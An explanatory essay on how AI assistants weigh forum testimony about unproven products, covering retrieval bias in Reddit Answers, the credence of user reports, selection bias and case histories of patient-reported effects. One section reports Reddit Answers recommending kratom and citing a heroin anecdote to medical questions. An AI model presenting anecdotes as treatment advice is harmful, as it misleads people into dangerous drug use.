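# How AI systems should weigh community testimony about unproven products

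## What the assistant is being asked to do

Before buying a supplement, a gadget or a treatment, many people look up what earlier buyers wrote about it on internet forums. Some now ask an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, to read the forums and tell them whether the product works. Reddit, which hosts thousands of user-run forums, has its own tool for such questions, called Reddit Answers. It grew from 1 million to 15 million weekly users during 2025, according to ContentGrip's *Reddit's AI search ambitions hint at a bigger play*. Search Engine Land's *Reddit says 80 million people now use its search weekly* reported that Reddit's executives told investors people increasingly research products by asking online communities like Reddit's.

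The request becomes difficult when nobody has tested the product, or when the tests found no benefit, because the posts are then nearly all the favourable evidence there is. Suppose a company has sold 50,000 wristbands for knee pain, and an assistant finds 400 forum posts that report a result, of which 340 describe an improvement and 60 do not. Every later step, from estimating who posts to wording the final answer, uses this invented example. Of the posts, 85% are favourable, but even if each concerns a different wristband, they cover only 0.8% of those sold.

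### Three questions in one

A person who asks "does the wristband work?" may want to know any of three things.

The question *"What do users say?"* is about the forums, so the posts are the right evidence for it. A fair answer covers the 60 posts as well as the 340, and can include practical details that no laboratory would bother to test, such as whether the strap irritates the skin.

A user who asks "Does it work?" wants to know whether the wristband helps sore knees. Answering "yes" is an efficacy claim, which means claiming that the product itself causes the benefit, not just that users felt one. All 340 people could be telling the truth about their knees even if the wristband does nothing, since sore knees often get better anyway.

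The answer to *Should I buy it?* also depends on the price, the risks, the refund policy and the alternatives. Someone might reasonably buy a cheap, harmless wristband that is unproven but refuse an unproven injection with the same evidence behind it. They might also turn down a treatment that works because it costs too much.

EMARKETER's *Reddit bets its future on becoming the internet's answer engine* reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site is particularly good at "questions that have no answers", where people want many perspectives. Which knee brace is most comfortable on a long walk is close to that kind of question. But the question of whether a wristband reduces knee pain has an answer, even if nobody knows it yet, and collecting more perspectives may not help find it.

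Users rarely say which question they mean. The assistant can ask, or it can answer the three questions separately. It should not answer "does it work?" by counting what the product's users say.

### From many posts to one text

An assistant that searches the web turns the question into one or more searches, retrieves pages or passages, and writes a single text from them, usually with links. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) calls such systems generative search engines and describes how they shift readers from clicking through a list of results toward reading one synthesized response.

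*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to forum posts as they are turned into an AI answer. The study drew 10,000 questions from real posts in 20 Reddit communities, put each one to Reddit Answers three times, and compared the 30,000 answers with the original discussions. The communities covered topics such as personal finance, parenting, health anxiety and technical support. None was a forum for enthusiasts of a product, so the exact figures may not apply to those forums, though the stages a post goes through would be the same.

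Retrieval was unstable. When the researchers repeated a question about five hours later, the tool fetched exactly the same set of posts 42% of the time for questions from large communities and 25% of the time for questions from small ones. It usually wrote nearly the same text when the posts were the same, but almost never when they differed. Two people who ask about the wristband on the same day could therefore get answers based on different buyers' posts, and results for a niche product are probably closer to those for small communities.

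The tool then used only some of the comments in each discussion, and these tended to be ones that other users had already voted up. Ranked by votes within its thread, the typical comment it used was at the 91st percentile, while the typical unused comment was at the 45th. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those in the answers. Goyal and colleagues could not manipulate votes on a live site, so they cannot say that votes caused the choice. Even so, if the wristband's fans vote down posts from people it did not help, some of the 60 unfavourable posts may never reach the answer.

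Few readers follow the links to check what the assistant wrote. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, found that when a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. Reddit has made a similar complaint as a publisher, according to the headline of Southern's *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (2026). Most readers will therefore see only the assistant's version of the posts.

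Not every assistant consults forums unprompted. Goyal and colleagues asked 1,000 of the same questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, both now well behind current models, and only 18 of 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit. But in Pew's data, Reddit was among the three sites that Google's summaries cited most. When a user says "read the forums", the user has already decided whether the assistant should consult them.

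### Unproven, disproved and implausible products

A product is *unproven* if no adequate test has shown that it has its claimed effect. An adequate test, roughly, compares what happens with and without the product in a way that limits the influence of expectation and chance. Many grey-market peptides are unproven. People take these short chains of amino acids in the hope of healing faster or ageing more slowly, often without any adequate human trial to support their use. Peptides became a hugely popular subject on r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs. 404 Media reported that the moderators then banned new posts about them because sellers had been trying to manipulate the discussion.

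A *disproved* product, such as ginkgo extract for preventing dementia, has failed an adequate test. In the Ginkgo Evaluation of Memory study, published in 2008, researchers gave about 3,000 older Americans either ginkgo or a placebo and followed them for around six years. The ginkgo group developed dementia no less often than the placebo group. This result applies only to the claim the researchers tested, at the dose they used. Ginkgo taken for another purpose is unproven, and an assistant should not treat it as disproved.

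A product is *implausible* if its claimed effect would conflict with what is already well established. One example is an expensive network cable that is supposed to make streamed music sound warmer. The cable carries the music as packets of numbers. The equipment detects damaged packets, and the player stores the data before playing it, so any working cable delivers the same recording. A defender of the cable could still argue that it carries electrical noise into the player, but that is a narrower claim, which an engineer can test by measuring the noise.

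A claim is implausible if it seems unlikely to be true before anyone has tested it. An implausible product may also be unproven or disproved, and occasionally one may work. An assistant therefore needs to judge both how plausible a product's claims are and whether they have been tested. A new peptide and many cables are untested, but the same enthusiastic posts should persuade a reader less about the cable because its claims are less plausible.

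### Testimony and laundering

*Testimony* is what people say about their own experience with a product, such as "My knee stopped hurting after two weeks" or "I wore it for a month and felt nothing". A single report of this kind is an anecdote. Text that looks like testimony may not be based on any experience, because sellers plant posts and language models write some web pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos used a detector of AI-written text to check the sources that four generative search engines cited on politics, health and the environment, and it flagged about 16% of them.

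*Laundering* is restating anecdotes so that they look like stronger evidence than they are. It can happen in small steps that each look like ordinary editing. Suppose the assistant restates the post about the knee that stopped hurting after two weeks as "users find relief within two weeks". The reader can no longer tell whether that means one user or three hundred. The assistant then changes it to "wear it for at least two weeks for best results". Now it is giving advice and assuming that the wristband works, when the user had asked whether it does.

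Goyal and colleagues found that words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments that Reddit Answers quoted, and 0.06% of the answers it built from them. The general-purpose models also used few such words, about 0.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.9% for GPT-5. Some of the drop is only grammatical, since a program summarizing other people has little reason to write "I". But the summary may not show in any other way that a claim came from personal experience, so one person's claim can read the same as a claim that many comments support. The researchers call this effect "evidentiary flattening". They did not test whether it misled readers, a question for the experiments on how summaries change meaning.

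### Two tools built on forum posts

In March 2025 Google launched "What People Suggest", a feature for mobile users in the United States that used AI to sort perspectives from online health discussions into themes. Google's *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* gives the example of a person with arthritis who wants to know how others with the condition exercise. eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) reports that critics objected because the material came from forum conversations and social posts rather than from medical professionals. In March 2026 Google confirmed to The Guardian that it had removed the feature. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes 'What People Suggest,' Expands Health AI Tools* (2026), a spokesperson said the removal was part of a "broader simplification" of the results page and had nothing to do with quality or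 safety.

The critics' objection is stronger when patients discuss whether a supplement slows arthritis, where they are a poor source, than when they describe how they manage to exercise with it, where they are a sensible one. A feature that sorts posts into themes can easily present both kinds of post in the same way.

Google soon returned to forum posts. In May 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced that Google's AI answers would include a preview of perspectives from public discussions and social media, with links and the name of the author or community. This shows readers more about where a claim came from than a paraphrase does. But Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* noted that the heading over the quotations in Google's sample image was "Expert Advice". The heading varies with the query,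 and MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026) lists "Community Perspectives" as another. Putting "Expert Advice" over a stranger's post about a supplement would present the post as expert opinion, even if it were quoted word for word.

The Reddit Answers case was more alarming. The OECD's *Reddit AI Chatbot Recommends Dangerous Drug Use* (2025) lists it under 16 October 2025. A health worker who had posted in r/FamilyMedicine, a forum about family practice, saw Reddit's app suggest an AI answer titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", which recommended kratom, a herbal extract. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*, the original news report, cited a US Food and Drug Administration warning of liver toxicity, seizures and addiction, and the Mayo Clinic's description of kratom as "unsafe and ineffective". By the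 health worker's account, which Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) reproduces, the first post behind the answer urged people to stop their prescribed medication and take high doses of kratom.

Reddit told 404 Media that it had updated the tool so that these suggested answers would no longer appear beside conversations on sensitive topics. As Reddit described it, the update changed where answers appear but did not address how the tool chooses and rewrites posts. Moderators had also complained that they could not switch the feature off in their own forums, and Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin for pain* found no sign that Reddit planned to let them. The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine posted a notice telling members to disregard the tool's answers.

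The kratom answer fits the definition of laundering well because it turned people's stories about a drug into an entry in a list of treatments. The fault in the heroin answer was that it responded to a medical question with an anecdote. The health worker had asked about the medical indications for heroin, and Futurism's *Reddit's AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids* quotes the tool's reply that one Redditor claimed heroin had saved their life but had also led to addiction. The reply already presented this as one user's claim, and more careful attribution would not have fixed the problem.

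## Deciding what users' reports can establish

Careful attribution could not fix the heroin answer, so an assistant should work out what the posts can establish before it summarizes any of them. It has to judge each claim separately, because one post often contains several. A wristband buyer might write: "Arrived in three days, soft strap, knee stopped hurting within a week. It works by improving your circulation. Two years in, no problems." The buyer knows better than anyone when the parcel came and how the strap feels, but probably does not know what the wristband does to the circulation. The buyer also implies that the wristband stopped the pain.

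### What a buyer is able to judge

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson separated the qualities a buyer can check before paying from those the buyer learns only through use. The cut of a dress is a *search quality*, since the shopper can try it on. The taste of a brand of tinned tuna is an *experience quality*, since somebody has to open the tin and taste it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the *credence quality*, which a buyer cannot judge even after using the product in the normal way. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so the patient's experience does not show whether the operation was necessary.

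Forums are most useful for experience qualities, which only owners can report, such as whether the wristband's strap frays after a month. The assistant can read search qualities, such as price and width, off the seller's page. For most products, efficacy is a credence quality, meaning that buyers cannot verify it even after use. A wearer can report that their knee hurts less, but cannot compare this with how the same knee would have felt without the wristband.

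The table sorts the wristband threads on this basis. The sample posts are as invented as the wristband.

| Kind of claim | Sample post | Kind of quality | What the posts can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort and build | "The clasp broke in week three" | Experience | Clasps do break, and how. Several independent posts make a design fault likely. |
| Delivery and refunds | "They ignored my refund request" | Experience | The seller has treated some buyers this way. The written refund policy is a search quality. |
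| Felt benefit | "My knee hurts less now" | Experience | These wearers felt better after they began wearing it. |
| Side effects | "I got a rash under the strap" | Experience for the rash, credence for its cause in most cases | A rash occurred. The wristband is a suspect, and a strong one if the rash has the shape of the strap. |
| Efficacy | "This fixed my knee" | Credence in most cases | Very little, unless the effect is dramatic. |
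| Mechanism | "It improves your circulation" | Credence | Nothing. Someone has to measure the circulation. |
| Long-term safety | "Two years and no problems" | Credence in most cases | This wearer has noticed no problem so far. |

An assistant can often still use an efficacy claim by moving it up two rows, counting it as a felt benefit and leaving out the cause. "This fixed my knee" is poor evidence that the wristband works, but decent evidence that the writer's knee improved after they put it on. Restating claims this way reverses laundering, since each restatement makes the claim weaker and easier to defend.

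A large number of posts helps least with judging long-term safety. Suppose that none of the 400 posts mentions a serious injury. Under a standard statistical rule, an event that nobody in a random sample has had could still have a true rate as high as about three divided by the sample size. For 400 people that is 0.75%, or 375 people if 50,000 wear the wristband. The people who post are not a random sample, so the true rate could be even higher. Threads about a product that went on sale three years ago would also miss any harm that takes ten years to appear. Darby and Karni acknowledged that the distinction between experience and credence qualities is less clear when a quality shows itself only after long use.

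### When a report alone is enough

Sometimes a user can see that a product works. Doctors accepted ether for anaesthesia, insulin for diabetes and stitches for large wounds without a randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to the treatment or a comparison. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) tried to explain why that was reasonable and derive a rule from the explanation.

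Glasziou and colleagues give the example of a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother closes the clear nostril with a finger and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes loose. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 ten-second periods and then moved in the one when she blew. They divide the rate of success during treatment by the rate without it. Since zero successes in 720 periods would mean dividing by zero, they count half a success, which gives 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720), or 1,440.

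The same calculation works for slower treatments. If a port-wine stain, a kind of birthmark, has not changed for ten years and then fades within three months of laser treatment, the comparison is one improvement in 3 months against half an improvement in 120 months, a ratio of 80. Among patients who had an operation that wraps part of the stomach around the gullet to stop acid reflux, 95% had abnormal test results before surgery and about 5% did afterwards, a ratio of roughly 20.

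Glasziou and colleagues suggest accepting an effect as real when this ratio is above 10 and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance is below 1%. They chose 10 because simulations had suggested that hidden differences between treated and untreated people would have to be implausibly large to produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. They call it a rule of thumb and say the matter will always need judgement. They warn that studies without random assignment badly misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where the ratios were only about 2.

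The rule depends heavily on how predictable the condition is without treatment. A stuck bead or a birthmark is stable, and a cataract gets steadily worse. Colds clear up on their own, eczema and depression fluctuate, and migraine comes in episodes. Glasziou and colleagues say that individual cases are liable to mislead when a condition fluctuates or comes and goes, and many of the products enthusiasts discuss are for such conditions.

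The wristband does badly on this test. Even if 85% of all wearers improved, as in the posts, a ratio of 10 would require that no more than 8.5% of similar people without a wristband improved over the same period. That is hard to believe, because knee pain fluctuates and often gets better anyway.

A single success can also mislead when the condition is stable, because people tend to report the times a trick worked. Glasziou and colleagues therefore looked for a series of cases and found one where the mother's breath dislodged the object in 15 of 19 children. An assistant that finds one post about a spectacular success should likewise look for people who tried the same thing and failed.

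Users' reports can establish some claims about a product but not others. A hearing aid makes sounds louder as soon as the wearer switches it on, so users' reports are enough to establish that effect. Its effect on the wearer's social life is slower and harder to predict, and Glasziou and colleagues think randomized trials detect it most reliably.

Users can strengthen their own evidence by stopping the product and starting it again. Doctors call the restart a *rechallenge*. If a symptom disappears each time someone starts using a device and returns each time they stop, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. So a report is most trustworthy by itself when it describes a large, fast effect on a stable condition, and the effect disappears when the person stops and returns when they restart. AI systems should consider posts that describe this separately, because they are rare and are stronger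 evidence than a hundred posts that say "works great".

However, rechallenge does not rule out expectation as the cause. A wearer knows when the wristband is on, and that knowledge could produce the whole pattern for an outcome like pain. Expectation is much less of a worry when the outcome is something visible, such as a bead on the floor.

### Reports of harm

A buyer loses little by giving up an unproven wristband over a false alarm, but a missed hazard may injure someone. This is the main reason to share a report of harm when equally thin evidence of benefit would not be worth sharing. Tests can also miss rare harms. If the wristband seriously injured one wearer in 10,000, about five of 50,000 wearers would be injured, but a trial of 300 people would probably include no injuries.

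The argument weakens when the product has a proven benefit. Frightening someone away from an effective vaccine can do more harm than the side effect would. Even then, the assistant should report the signal along with the known benefit.

The best-known attempt to find out how often such reports are right is Venning's *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (1982). Venning, a medical officer in the British health department, searched the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals for first reports of suspected drug reactions and looked at what had become of them 18 years later. Of the 52 reports, five came from deliberate investigations, and the other 47 were essentially anecdotes from doctors, many about a single patient.

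In 14 of the 47, the cause was hardly in doubt. Some patients collapsed immediately after a dose, and others lost skin colour where they had received hydrocortisone. Another 14 were convincing for other reasons. In five of these, the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. One of those patients became short-sighted on the antibiotic tetracycline. In eight, the reaction fitted what doctors already knew about the drug or the illness. In one, five patients developed a very rare kidney disorder, and all had taken degraded tetracycline.

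That left 19 reports that needed checking. Later evidence confirmed seven of them, and 12 remained unconfirmed after 18 years.

Venning counted 35 of the 47 reports as correct, or about three in four, but thought that rate a poor way to use the results. It also includes 28 reports that Venning accepted without later confirmation because they were convincing on their face. Venning looked for confirmation only where there was reasonable doubt, and found it for 7 of the remaining 19 reports. That second rate is more useful for an assistant, because most forum posts about side effects resemble the doubtful reports more than the convincing ones. Even that rate may be too high, since the 1963 reports came from doctors who had examined the patient and persuaded a journal editor.

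The seven confirmed reports included one that oral contraceptives could cause heart attacks. A study supported it seven years later, and doctors did not generally accept it until 13 years after the original report. Venning (1983) later analysed 18 important drug reactions in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* and found that the first alerts were almost always anecdotal. Venning started from reactions that had turned out to be real, so this finding does not mean anecdotes are usually right, but it does show that medicine would lose early warnings of real reactions by ignoring them.

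Most suspected drug reactions don't get a proper check. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, followed up 56 suspected reactions that researchers had found by searching databases of side-effect reports for unusual patterns. They found no later study that confirmed any of them, and one that found no link. Of 63 published case reports examined in earlier work, 52 had received no detailed evaluation almost six years later, and controlled studies had supported only three. A suspicion that nobody has investigated is still open, so these results don't show how often such suspicions are wrong. An assistant that finds no confirmation of a suspected reaction should also check whether anyone has investigated it.

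A harm signal does not prove that the product caused the harm or show how often the harm happens. Loke and colleagues stress that the databases lack a denominator, because they hold the number of reports but not the number of people who took the drug. Forums have the same gap. Common complaints are especially hard to interpret. One of Venning's 12 unconfirmed reports was of hair loss with oral contraceptives, and further anecdotes about it had come in since 1963. Venning did not count them as confirmation, because hair loss is common in the general population and some women on the pill would lose hair anyway.

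If two wearers report blistered skin under the wristband's clasp, the assistant should mention it, say that it comes from two posts, and note that a blister in the shape of the clasp is fairly good evidence about the cause. It can also mention two reports of tiredness, but they give much less reason to suspect the wristband. The assistant can look for reports from people who have already tried the product again after a bad reaction, but it should not suggest that anyone do so to confirm the cause.

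### Late periods, cluster headaches and lithium

Research has sometimes confirmed what patients reported first. In other cases, researchers still do not know whether patients were right, or what patients hoped for did not happen.

After COVID-19 vaccination began, many people reported changes to their periods. One study covered in the review *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination* analysed 24,090 such reports. The reports could not show whether vaccination caused the changes, because periods vary anyway. Researchers could find out by using cycles that some people had logged in apps since before their first dose. In an international cohort of 19,622 people, most of them vaccinated, Edelman and colleagues found that cycles were 0.71 days longer around the first dose and 0.56 days longer around the second than among unvaccinated people. *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle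 length in the Apple Women's Health Study*, which used 128,094 logged cycles, found increases of 0.50 and 0.39 days for the two doses of the mRNA vaccines, after which cycles returned to their earlier average length. *Older adolescents and young adults may be at higher risk for changes* (Payne, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a small, temporary increase in cycle length as a consistent finding in adult women.

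The people who reported a change were right that one could happen, and the measurements showed that it was small on average. An average can hide larger changes in individuals because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. In another study in the review, 9% of participants reported longer cycles and 7% reported shorter ones. Individuals also couldn't be sure that the vaccine had caused a late period. *Associations Among Menstrual Cycle Length, Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19), and Vaccination* (Alvergne, Boniface and colleagues, 2023) found that catching the disease was associated with a change of similar size.

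Cluster headache causes attacks of extreme pain, often in bouts that last weeks or months and then stop. For over two decades, patients have told each other online that psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, or LSD can end a bout, but this is still unsettled. *Response of cluster headache to psilocybin and LSD* (2006) reported interviews with 53 patients who had tried either drug. Of the 26 who had taken psilocybin during attacks, 22 said it stopped the attacks, and 25 of 48 psilocybin users said it ended a whole bout. These proportions are high, but everyone in the sample had chosen to take the drugs, and bouts also end without treatment.

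In *Exploratory investigation of a patient-informed low-dose psilocybin pulse regimen*, Schindler, Sewell and colleagues (2022) then tested the patients' own method of taking three low doses about five days apart, each in the middle of the range patients use. They randomly assigned 16 people to psilocybin or a placebo and analysed 14. Neither the patients nor the research staff knew who had received which. Over three weeks, attacks fell by 3.2 a week with psilocybin and hardly changed with the placebo. With so few people, a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in four even if psilocybin did nothing (p = 0.251), so the trial doesn't establish whether the method works.

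Two later studies report more promising results but provide weaker evidence. *Psilocybin pulse regimen reduces cluster headache attack frequency* (2024) reports that when ten participants from the original trial took psilocybin again, their attacks fell from 18.4 to 9.8 a week. It compares the patients with their own earlier diaries rather than with people on a placebo. Their starting rate was also about twice the average at the start of the original trial, so some may have returned when their headaches were unusually bad and likely to ease. *CCH attack frequency reduction after psilocybin correlates with hypothalamic functional connectivity* describes a Danish trial in which attacks fell by an average of 31% among ten patients, all of whom knew they were taking psilocybin.

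Placebo-controlled trials of LSD are under way. In 2026, trial registers still listed University Hospital Basel's *Lysergic Acid Diethylamide (LSD) as Treatment for Cluster Headache*, which began in 2019, as recruiting, and Radboud University Medical Center's *LSD to Improve Cluster Headache Impact Trial (LICIT)* as enrolling. A 2026 review, *Classic Psychedelics for Treating Chronic Pain*, credits these drugs with "profound therapeutic and prophylactic potential" for cluster headache and migraine. The psilocybin trials do not support a claim that strong, and an assistant that repeated the phrase would be repeating an exaggeration. Psilocybin remains unproven for cluster headache and is well worth testing.

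The lithium case began with a small Italian study of ALS, also called motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses people and is usually fatal within a few years. The study compared 16 patients who took lithium and riluzole, a standard ALS drug, with 28 who took riluzole alone, and its results suggested that lithium might halt the disease. *Could digital patient communities be the launch pad for patient-centric trial design?* reports that patients rushed to get prescriptions, and that within six months 160 of them were tracking their progress together online, many of them on PatientsLikeMe, a website where people with the same illness record symptoms and treatments.

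The ALS patients' data on lithium could easily have misled them. Fox News noted that patients chose for themselves whether to take lithium and could watch other users' results as they came in. People who seek out an experimental drug may also differ from those who do not, and ALS progresses much faster in some people than in others.

PatientsLikeMe responded by choosing its comparison patients carefully. Members had been filling in a standard questionnaire about functions such as walking, swallowing and breathing. According to Okun (2018), in *Virtual Trials*, the company's algorithm matched patients on their scores from before treatment. Someone who had been declining quickly before taking lithium was compared with others who had been declining quickly without it. *Accelerated clinical discovery using self-reported patient data collected online* (2011) matched 149 lithium users to 447 other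 patients in this way and found no effect of lithium on the disease after 12 months.

Randomized trials produced similar results. Maugh (2010) reported the first, in which 22 of 40 patients on lithium had declined by six points on the questionnaire within six months, compared with 20 of 44 on a placebo. The researchers had hoped to enrol 250 people but stopped the trial.

That disproves lithium for ALS patients in general, though perhaps not for all of them. When researchers looked again at the trial data, patients with changes in a gene called UNC13A seemed to have done better on lithium (MND Australia, 2024). Patterns found by searching old data often fail to hold up, so the researchers ran a new placebo-controlled trial in patients with the relevant gene variant. The register entry for TRICALS Foundation's *Magnet Study* lists the trial as ended on 1 November 2025 but gives no outcome,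 so lithium is still unproven for that group.

The sound reports came from people who were in a position to see what they claimed. Neither the sincerity of the reports nor their number distinguished the sound ones from the rest. Someone who notices a late period can compare it with earlier ones. Cluster headache patients can count their attacks accurately, but they cannot tell whether psilocybin ended a bout or the bout was about to end anyway. ALS patients were in the worst position, because they keep declining even on a drug that slows the disease, and they cannot feel how much faster they would have declined without it.

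PatientsLikeMe also relied on the same kind of people reporting on themselves over the internet, but it got the right answer because it had scores from before treatment and a comparison group of patients who did not take lithium, both of which the wristband threads lack. If a few hundred wearers had rated their knees every week for two months before buying, and similar people without wristbands had done the same, their reports would be much stronger evidence than the 400 posts.

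### Believing people and doubting their explanations

Many people with long illnesses are used to being doubted, and some may object that sorting their words in this way is more of the same. Philosophers call the wrong they have in mind *epistemic injustice*. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* credits the idea to Miranda Fricker and describes it as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". One form is *testimonial injustice*, in which a listener believes a speaker less because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that ill people are especially vulnerable to it because of negative stereotypes about them and the way modern healthcare works. In earlier work, quoted in *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare*, they describe clinicians who see patients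 as "cognitively unreliable" or "emotionally compromised".

An assistant could commit this injustice. Suppose members of a chronic fatigue forum and members of a cycling forum make the same claim about the same supplement, and the assistant presents the cyclists as experienced users and the patients as desperate, even though nothing about the evidence justifies the difference.

The usual reply is that one can believe someone's experience and doubt their explanation of it. Wearers know best how their knees feel, but that gives them little help in working out what caused a change. *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare* defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than they reasonably deserve. The dispute is therefore about how much credibility a causal claim deserves, and a claim based on trying a product on one fluctuating knee doesn't deserve much,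 whoever makes it. The same applies to a professor of orthopaedics who wore the wristband for a month. If the assistant would take the professor's word for it but not other wearers', the objection is right and the assistant is judging the speaker.

I think the reply is sound, but people can abuse it. Doctors who tell patients "I believe that you feel ill" sometimes then add their own explanation, with no more evidence than the patient had. Anyone who accepted the reports of late periods in 2021 but confidently attributed them all to stress would have been wrong. Telling the 340 wristband wearers that it was all a placebo effect would likewise be another causal claim that nobody has tested. The assistant can say that the cause is unknown and describe the kind of test that would reveal it.

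Kidd and Carel also discuss *hermeneutical injustice*, where people struggle to understand or explain an experience because the shared language has no good words for it. A fixed list of claim types can make this worse. If several wearers describe an odd sensation that is neither a benefit nor quite a side effect, the assistant should report it in their own words, even though the table has no row for it.

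## Estimating who posts and who stays silent

If each of the 400 wristband posts comes from a different buyer, 49,600 buyers have posted no result. Based on the posts alone, the number of buyers who improved could be anywhere from 340 out of 50,000, if none of the silent buyers did, to 49,940, if all of them did. A narrower range requires an assumption about how the buyers who posted differ from those who did not. *Selection bias* is the distortion that such differences cause.

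### How a forum loses its unhappy users

The bias begins before anyone has worn the wristband, because people seldom pay for something they expect to fail. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, call this purchasing bias. They gave 66 students the same randomly chosen music CD to rate, and the 60 who did gave it 3.12 stars out of five on average. Amazon's reviewers, who had chosen both to buy the CD and to review it, gave it an average of 3.54. In a wristband forum, purchasing bias shows in posts written before the parcel arrives, such as "Ordered mine after reading this thread, can't wait."

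Disappointed users then stop posting. Someone whose knee hurts as much in week three as in week one will probably stop wearing the wristband, and has little reason to keep visiting a forum about it. These users leave behind diaries that end after a few entries and unanswered replies asking "Any update?" After a year or two, most of the regular members still wear the wristband, and they are the ones who answer newcomers' questions.

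Downvotes and moderation hide some of the complaints people post. Heavily downvoted comments sink in the thread, and Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit Answers rarely used them. Other signs that a forum suppresses complaints include rules against "negativity", labels showing that a moderator removed a comment, and regulars who tell every disappointed newcomer that they used the product incorrectly. Moderators also remove spam and insults, so an assistant cannot assume that every removed comment was a complaint.

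People who improved are also more eager to talk about it. *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments* (de Barra, 2017) suggests that some people stay silent about a failed treatment because reporting it would reveal that they are still ill and might make them look foolish for choosing it. A sign of this in the threads is a member who disappears for months and returns only to announce a success.

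Angry people post too. Hu and colleagues describe reviewers as people who want to "brag or moan". More than 60% of the CD's Amazon ratings were either one star or five, compared with fewer than 10% of the students' ratings. A wristband buyer who gets a rash or is refused a refund has something to moan about, but one whose wristband does nothing has less reason to post, so "no change" is probably the result most often missing from the threads.

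### Amazon reviewers and trial participants

To measure the bias, a researcher needs results from people who would have been counted whether or not they chose to post. Clinical trials come close because they try to follow up everyone who enrols. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared 1,901 Amazon reviews of weight-loss and fertility products with the results of clinical studies.

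The weight-loss product was the Atkins diet book. In trials, people on the diet lost about 7 kg on average over six months. Amazon reviewers reported losing about 25 kg. One trial team shared individual results for its participants, who had received the book and met a dietitian weekly for eight weeks. At six months, 19 of 71 trial participants (27%) had lost at least 10 kg, compared with 64 of 69 reviewers (93%).

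The fertility products were herbal and vitamin pills with no strong evidence that they worked, and de Barra and colleagues assumed they did little. They compared the reviewers with 346 German women whom other researchers had followed while they tried to conceive. In the first menstrual cycle, 100 of 190 reviewers became pregnant (53%), compared with 129 of 340 women in the German study (38%). The gap was similar in the second cycle, and in the third it was small enough to be due to chance.

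The German women should have been more likely to conceive than the reviewers, because the researchers had taught them to time intercourse and had excluded couples with fertility problems. Reviewers who said how long they had already been trying typically said a year.

People might be especially reluctant to report that an unorthodox remedy failed, so de Barra repeated the comparison with products that health services recommend. The 2017 study used 1,675 reviews of the weight-loss drug Orlistat and the cholesterol-lowering products Benecol and CholestOff. Benecol reviewers reported an average fall in cholesterol of 45 mg/dl, compared with 14 in trials. CholestOff reviewers reported an average fall of 30, compared with 13 in trials. Orlistat reviewers reported losing about 14 kg, while trial participants lost about 7 kg, according to the University of Aberdeen's press release about the study,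 *Don't believe the hype!* Science News' *Online reviews can make over-the-counter drugs look way too effective* puts the losses after three months of use at about 10 kg for reviewers and two or three for trial participants.

These products do work a little, so de Barra could compare the size of the distortion with the size of the benefit. The benefit was the difference between trial participants who took the product and those in the comparison groups. The distortion was the difference between reviewers and the trial participants who took the product. The distortion was about three times the benefit for CholestOff, four times for Orlistat and six times for Benecol.

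De Barra and colleagues also tested whether reviews this favourable change what people choose. In three online experiments with about 100 people each, participants read three reviews of each of two diet books and said which diet they would start. One book had typical Amazon reviews, averaging about 4.4 stars. For the other, the researchers chose less positive reviews, averaging about 3.5 stars, and edited the weight losses to match those in the trials. People strongly preferred the diet with the typical reviews. They still did when the reviews differed only in how positive they were, but they had no preference when the reviews differed only in the amount of weight lost. An assistant that corrects the numbers in a summary but keeps the reviewers' enthusiasm may therefore do little to correct the reader's impression.

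### Other explanations for the gap

Neither study watched people decide whether to post, so something other than keenness to share good news could explain part of the gap.

Reviews may be more favourable than trial results partly because reviewers use the product for longer. De Barra and colleagues compared reviewers and trial participants at similar times, but a reviewer who describes six months on a diet has usually stuck to it for six months, while a trial average can include people who gave up in week two. Research on semaglutide, a weight-loss injection, suggests how much this can matter. A 2026 review, *Real‐World vs. Randomized Trial Evidence for Incretin‐Based Therapies*, cites one study in which people who kept using the drug lost 14.6 kg. People in another study it cites, some of whom had stopped, lost 4.8 kg. The studies also differed in other ways, so quitting may not explain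 the whole difference. De Barra points out that reviews would be too favourable if people with bad results stopped using a product sooner, even if they were just as likely as others to talk about it while using it.

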